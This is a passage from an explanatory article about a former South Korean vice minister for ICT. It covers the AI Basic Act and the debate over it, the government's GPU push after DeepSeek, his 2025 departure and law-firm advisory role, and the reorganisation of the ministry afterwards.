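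Providers of generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output, including realistic fakes. Developers of "high-performance" AI, which the Act defines partly by the amount of computing used in training, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall under both the high-impact and the high-performance rules.

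The science minister can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Foreign companies above certain thresholds, such as a million daily users in South Korea, also need a representative in the country, according to the US International Trade Administration.

The Act's text supports Kang's phrase "minimum amount of regulation" but not his denial that it was a law for regulation. The Act bans no uses of AI, and a $20,000 fine is small for a large company. But its duties are binding on companies, and an order to suspend a service could cost far more than the fine. In Kang's defence, he was describing unfinished legislation, four months before lawmakers added the investigation power. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), an article by Yang Seung-yeop (양승엽) on the Act and social security, similarly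 concludes that the law combines Europe's emphasis on rights with America's emphasis on industry and leans somewhat towards industry.

His prediction that supervision would be decentralised also proved fairly accurate. DLA Piper says the Act has no single main supervisor, and expects the privacy, communications and competition regulators to keep handling AI in their own fields. But the science minister received the power to enforce the Act, so Kang's ministry gained more power than he had suggested in July.

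### Too heavy or too weak?

Companies objected most to the Act's vagueness and to the investigation power. At a parliamentary hearing on 25 February 2025, Park Seong-ho, chair of an internet companies' association, asked to delay the regulatory provisions by two to three years. He said that "high-impact" was hard to define and that the labelling rule left too little room for exemptions. Officials could also inspect a company's premises and records based on a complaint alone, which a competitor might file falsely. The law professor Choi Kyung-jin also worried about the definitions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*.

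Minister Yoo gave the ministry's answer three days before the Act passed. He promised to minimise regulation in the enforcement decree, the detailed rules that put the Act into practice, and said officials would not investigate every complaint because many were malicious. He also hoped the Act would become a global standard (The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Yusangim of MSIT*). His assurance was sensible, but it did not bind his successors, so companies had reason to want the limits in writing.

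Civil society groups had the opposite complaint. Four of them, including the lawyers' association Minbyun (민변) and the watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (참여연대), had submitted a detailed joint opinion, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), on the 11 bills pending in October. Once lawmakers had settled the text, it drew a backlash because it didn't prohibit any kind of AI.

Lee Hae-min, the lawmaker who had proposed the "high-impact" category, defended the omission. "You cannot regulate imagination," Lee said in The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. That is a weak answer, since the EU bans specific, known practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Lee had a better argument for the category itself, which is meant to protect a system's users and also other people it affects, such as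 job applicants rejected by a company's software.

The ministry had drafted the detailed rules by March 2025, while Kang was still vice minister, and planned to collect opinions on them in April (Shin & Kim's *과기정통부 국정 핵심과제 3차 국민보고 관련 시사점*, 2025). He does not seem to have commented publicly on the rules. The next government presented a draft decree on 8 September, with a guidance period before any fines (The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*). It refused to suspend the regulatory provisions (Choonsik Yoo's *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*, 2025). When the Act took effect, the ministry put off most investigations and fines for at least a year, which gave companies part of the delay they had asked for.

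Both sides criticized the Act. Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a critique from the American think tank ITIF, praised its support for industry but argued that its computing thresholds, labels and reporting duties would create paperwork without making companies more accountable. The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, argued that the draft decree left the law with little force. The two criticisms are compatible, because rules can take up companies' time and still do little to restrain a harmful system.

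### Computing power and DeepSeek

In Kang's last months in office, computing power became the ministry's most urgent AI concern. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention for models that performed about as well as ChatGPT at a much lower reported cost. On 6 February the ministry met with Naver, Kakao, LG, SK Telecom, KT and others to discuss DeepSeek. The companies called it "both a crisis and opportunities" and asked the government to invest in infrastructure. According to the ministry's 2023 survey, the country had only 1,961 of Nvidia's advanced H100 chips.

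Kang told the meeting that if government and industry worked together, "we can achieve our own success amid fierce global competition". He said the government would speed up a planned national AI computing centre and discuss a wider strategy later that month, according to The Korea Times' *Calls grow for stronger AI infrastructure in Korea amid rise of DeepSeek* (2025).

The GPU targets came from Kang's superiors. Two days before the meeting, Minister Yoo had said he wanted 30,000 GPUs by the end of 2026 or early 2027, instead of 2030, with about 15,000 of them in 2025 (The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Securing 15,000 GPUs Within This Year*). On 17 February the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, gave a lower figure of 10,000 for 2025, plus a supercomputer with about 8,000 more in the first half of 2026. Kang attended the committee meeting where Choi spoke, but The Asia Business Daily's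 *Government to Expand AI Computing with 18,000 GPUs* reports no remarks by him.

The plan did not fit well with Kang's warning in April 2024 that AI used too much electricity. DeepSeek's success suggested that clever design could replace some hardware, but the government responded mainly by buying more hardware, from Nvidia. The design of the computing centre was a partial answer, as it would start with foreign GPUs and gradually raise the share of Korean AI chips. Companies also argued, reasonably, that efficiency alone would not be enough. Naver's head of AI innovation, Ha Jung-woo, told lawmakers that DeepSeek's published cost of $6 million covered only the successful model, not the failures before it.

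On 1 May the Assembly approved an extra 1.9 trillion won for AI, including money for the 10,000 GPUs, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Supplementary Budget of 1.9 Trillion Won Finalized* reported.

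## Why did he leave office in June 2025, and what did he do next?

Kang left office because the government changed. President Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly voted it down within hours. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, which suspended his powers, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025. Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the early election that followed and took office on 4 June. Kang stayed in his post throughout, working under acting presidents for just over a third of his term and under Lee for less than four weeks.

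South Korean vice ministers have no fixed term, and a new president normally chooses new ones. Yoon replaced the Second Vice Minister 24 days after taking office in May 2022, and Lee did so after 25 days. On 29 June, Lee named vice ministers at five ministries, including justice, health and land. At MSIT he chose Ryu Je-myung, a career official who was then running the ministry's network policy. Kang left the next day.

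### No sign of a dismissal for misconduct

Lee's spokesperson praised Ryu's expertise and drive but gave no reason for replacing Kang, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office Appoints Five Deputy Ministers Including Lee Jin Soo*. The lack of explanation is weak evidence that nobody blamed Kang, since governments often replace officials without comment. However, when Yoon's office replaced both vice ministers in February 2024, it told reporters that the ministry needed reform.

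The First Vice Minister, Lee Chang-yoon, who handled science rather than ICT, soon lost his post as well. On 13 July, President Lee named Gu Hyeok-chae, the ministry's head of planning, to replace him (Financial News, *Gu Hyeok-chae, 1st Vice Minister of Ministry of Science and ICT*, 2025). Lee Chang-yoon held his own farewell ceremony two days later (The Asia Business Daily, *Strategist Who Led Quantum and Space, Vice Minister Lee Changyoon*). A failing on Kang's part would not explain why both men left within about two weeks of each other.

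The choice of Ryu also makes a dismissal for misconduct unlikely, because his career closely resembled Kang's. Ryu had run the Software Policy Division, worked at the KCC and taken charge of AI policy as a director general in 2021. He had also held a senior post on a digital government committee under Yoon, so Lee was not removing everyone who had served the previous president. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Ryu Jemyung Appointed as 2nd Vice Minister of Science and ICT*, Ryu entered government through the 37th administrative examination. This put him one year ahead of Kang and made him Kang's senior by the ministry's customs, so his promotion did not bring in a younger generation.

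The SK Telecom breach is the most plausible source of a grievance against Kang. A committee chairwoman from Lee's own party had criticised his answers about it, but the lawmakers who wanted a resignation wanted the minister to resign, not Kang. If Lee had wanted to punish the ministry over the breach, he would hardly have promoted Ryu, who headed the office that dealt with the mobile carriers and network security.

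Kang's term lasted 16 months and four days. The Asia Business Daily put it at about one year and five months when it reported his retirement, probably because it counted February 2024, when he served only four days, as a full month.

### The farewell ceremony

Kang held his retirement ceremony on 30 June at the government complex in Sejong, where the ministry has its offices. He broke with convention by giving his farewell address as a presentation, covering his career and the accidents and policies of his term. His main subject was AI. "We exist for innovation," he told younger officials, warning that they would fall behind without it. He urged them to treat work as an opportunity, meet many people and listen to them.

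Here he claimed to have been "driving" AI policy for seven to ten years, which somewhat overstates his role in the early part, when he ran a division. He also shared the credit with his colleagues, telling them that "we are now seeing our efforts bear fruit".

In his reply, Ryu, a friend of thirty years, called Kang a devoted colleague and promised to "carry on the path Vice Minister Kang has opened", The Asia Business Daily reported. Kang then pinned the vice minister's badge on Ryu's jacket. Ryu's promise was easy to believe because he had already followed much of Kang's path.

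### Senior adviser at Shin & Kim

Later in 2025 Kang joined Shin & Kim, one of South Korea's largest law firms, as a senior adviser. The firm's English biography gives the year but not the month. He works on AI, digital platforms and communications services, and the Korean version describes the work as research on laws and institutions, policy consulting and advice. Neither version lists a qualification as a lawyer. Korean law firms commonly hire former officials as advisers, or *gomun* (고문), because they know how ministries make and apply rules.

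Shin & Kim has hired other senior officials since. In April 2026 it recruited Nam Hyung-ki, a former vice minister in the office that coordinates government policy, to advise companies on regulatory risk and policy changes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SHIN & KIM Recruits Former Second Vice Minister Nam Hyungki*. 김 (2026) reported in *대통령비서실 고위공무원, 법무법인 세종 고문行* that a former senior official of the presidential office received clearance that October to become an adviser at the firm.

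The AI Basic Act gives such a firm plenty to advise on. Shin & Kim runs an AI centre that helps companies with legal, policy and business risks, and the firm warns on its website that companies cannot count on lasting success if they fail to spot regulatory obstacles early. In February 2026, three weeks after the Act took effect, the firm published a newsletter explaining whom it covers and what they must do. The newsletter describes the Act as both a legal basis for supporting the industry and a basic framework of regulation. In July 2024, Kang had stressed the support for industry and denied that the law was a framework of regulation. The newsletter gives the firm's reading of the Act and doesn't show that Kang has changed his, and his biographies do not mention the AI centre.

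Kang appears to have made no prominent public statement about AI between his farewell speech and late 2026, so his views on the finished Act, including the detailed rules his ministry was drafting when he left, remain unknown. This silence would be normal for an adviser, whose opinions go mainly to clients.

### The rules for former officials

South Korea restricts where senior officials can work for three years after they retire, to stop them from exerting undue influence on their old ministries. The restrictions cover law firms with annual turnover above 10 billion won (about $7 million), according to the Ministry of Personnel Management's *Employment Restrictions for Retired Civil Servants*. Shin & Kim's turnover is far above that.

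The government's Public Service Ethics Committee decides whether the new employer is closely connected to the official's work over the previous five years. Relevant work includes granting permits, awarding contracts, supervising and investigating. For most officials, the committee considers only the division where they served, but for senior ones it considers the whole ministry. For a former Second Vice Minister, it would therefore consider all of MSIT's dealings with an employer, including those on the science side.

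Even when there is a close connection, the committee can approve the job for special reasons such as national security, the public interest or the use of professional expertise. Financial News' *Police retirees blocked from moving to major companies and law firms* (2026) reports that in one batch of 94 cases in August 2026, the committee restricted ten people because of a connection and rejected ten others who had asked for special approval. It also asked the courts to fine people in four cases for starting jobs without a review.

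Two of the people in that batch had been vice ministers alongside Kang. The committee cleared Lee Chang-yoon to become vice president for research at Konkuk University. It barred Choi Nam-ho from a full-time advisory job at Samsung Global Research. President Lee had replaced Choi as a vice minister of trade, industry and energy on the same day he replaced Kang.

No report of the committee's decision on Kang has surfaced. The committee handles dozens of cases at a time and newspapers describe only some of them, so the lack of a report is not a sign of anything irregular. The committee also usually approves applications. The research institute Leaders Index counted 3,634 applicants from January 2022 to September 2025, of whom 3,297, or 90.7%, were free to take their new jobs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nearly Half of Retired Public Officials Joined Private Companies*. That figure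 covers many ranks of official and kinds of employer, so it is only a rough guide to how the committee treats a vice minister who joins a law firm.

### What happened to his old post

Lee's government kept the goal Kang had announced in March 2024 of making South Korea one of the world's top three countries in AI, and planned to put more than 100 trillion won ($72 billion) of public and private money into the industry. It made a larger change to who ran the policy. Lee appointed Ha Jung-woo, Naver's head of AI innovation, to a new post of senior presidential secretary for AI on 15 June 2025. Eight days later he nominated Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG AI Research, as science minister (Ahn, 2025, *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*).

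Bae had run LG AI Research since 2020, so he was very likely the LG executive who had asked Kang for tax credits in March 2024. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, welcomed Bae's nomination and told Ahn, "We can't afford to put a generalist or bureaucrat in that role." Lee evidently took a different view of the vice minister's post, to which he appointed Ryu. His office expected Ryu to work with Bae and Ha and to manage AI issues that involved several ministries. Ryu's three decades of experience as an official made him a sensible choice for that, especially since the minister and the presidential secretary had both come from companies.

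On 30 September the ministry announced that the Cabinet had approved a reorganisation making its minister a deputy prime minister. Bae would lead a new council of ministers on science, technology and AI, which would plan joint work and divide it among ministries. Kang had promised AI companies in 2024 that he would take bold policies to other ministries, but he could only try to persuade those ministries. A deputy prime minister has more authority to coordinate them but still has to win their cooperation.

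The ministry's AI policy bureau became a separate AI Policy Office. Kang had previously supervised AI alongside software and data as head of the Office of ICT Policy. One of the new AI office's two directors general took charge of policy, law, safety and the training of specialists. The other took charge of computing power, data, cloud services and getting public bodies and industry to use AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister System for Science, Technology, and Artificial Intelligence Officially Launched*.

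A Japan Science and Technology Agency report, *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026), finds that science policy changed direction between Yoon and Lee, with the change centred on AI, basic research and training talent. In AI, the clearest change was organisational, since the goal of ranking in the top three and the push for more computing power both predated Lee.

Responsibility for AI was still spread across several institutions in 2026. Some leading figures left because of elections, and the government had filled their posts by August. Under the new arrangement, the presidential office coordinates the ministries, a National AI Strategy Committee sets longer-term plans, and MSIT carries out policy under Bae, according to 장 (2026), in *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"*. Ha became the committee's vice chair. The new presidential secretary for AI was Lee Hae-min, apparently the lawmaker who had proposed the AI Basic Act's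 "high-impact" category.

Career officials remained important below that level. In September 2026 MSIT moved Um Yeol, the director general who had handled AI cooperation between ministries, to a senior AI policy post. ZDNet Korea's *'정책통' 엄열·'실행력' 김경만* (2026) described Um as an appointee experienced in policy and institutions, a description that would also have fit Kang.

The ministry has also begun to build AI services itself, work it would previously have contracted out. In November 2026 Kim Se-woong, a former vice president of Kakao, became head of a new unit for public AI services. The ministry hired 26 developers from the private sector, about 43% of the unit's staff, as fixed-term civil servants, according to iNews24's *국민AI서비스혁신추진단장에 김세웅 전 카카오 부사장* (2026).
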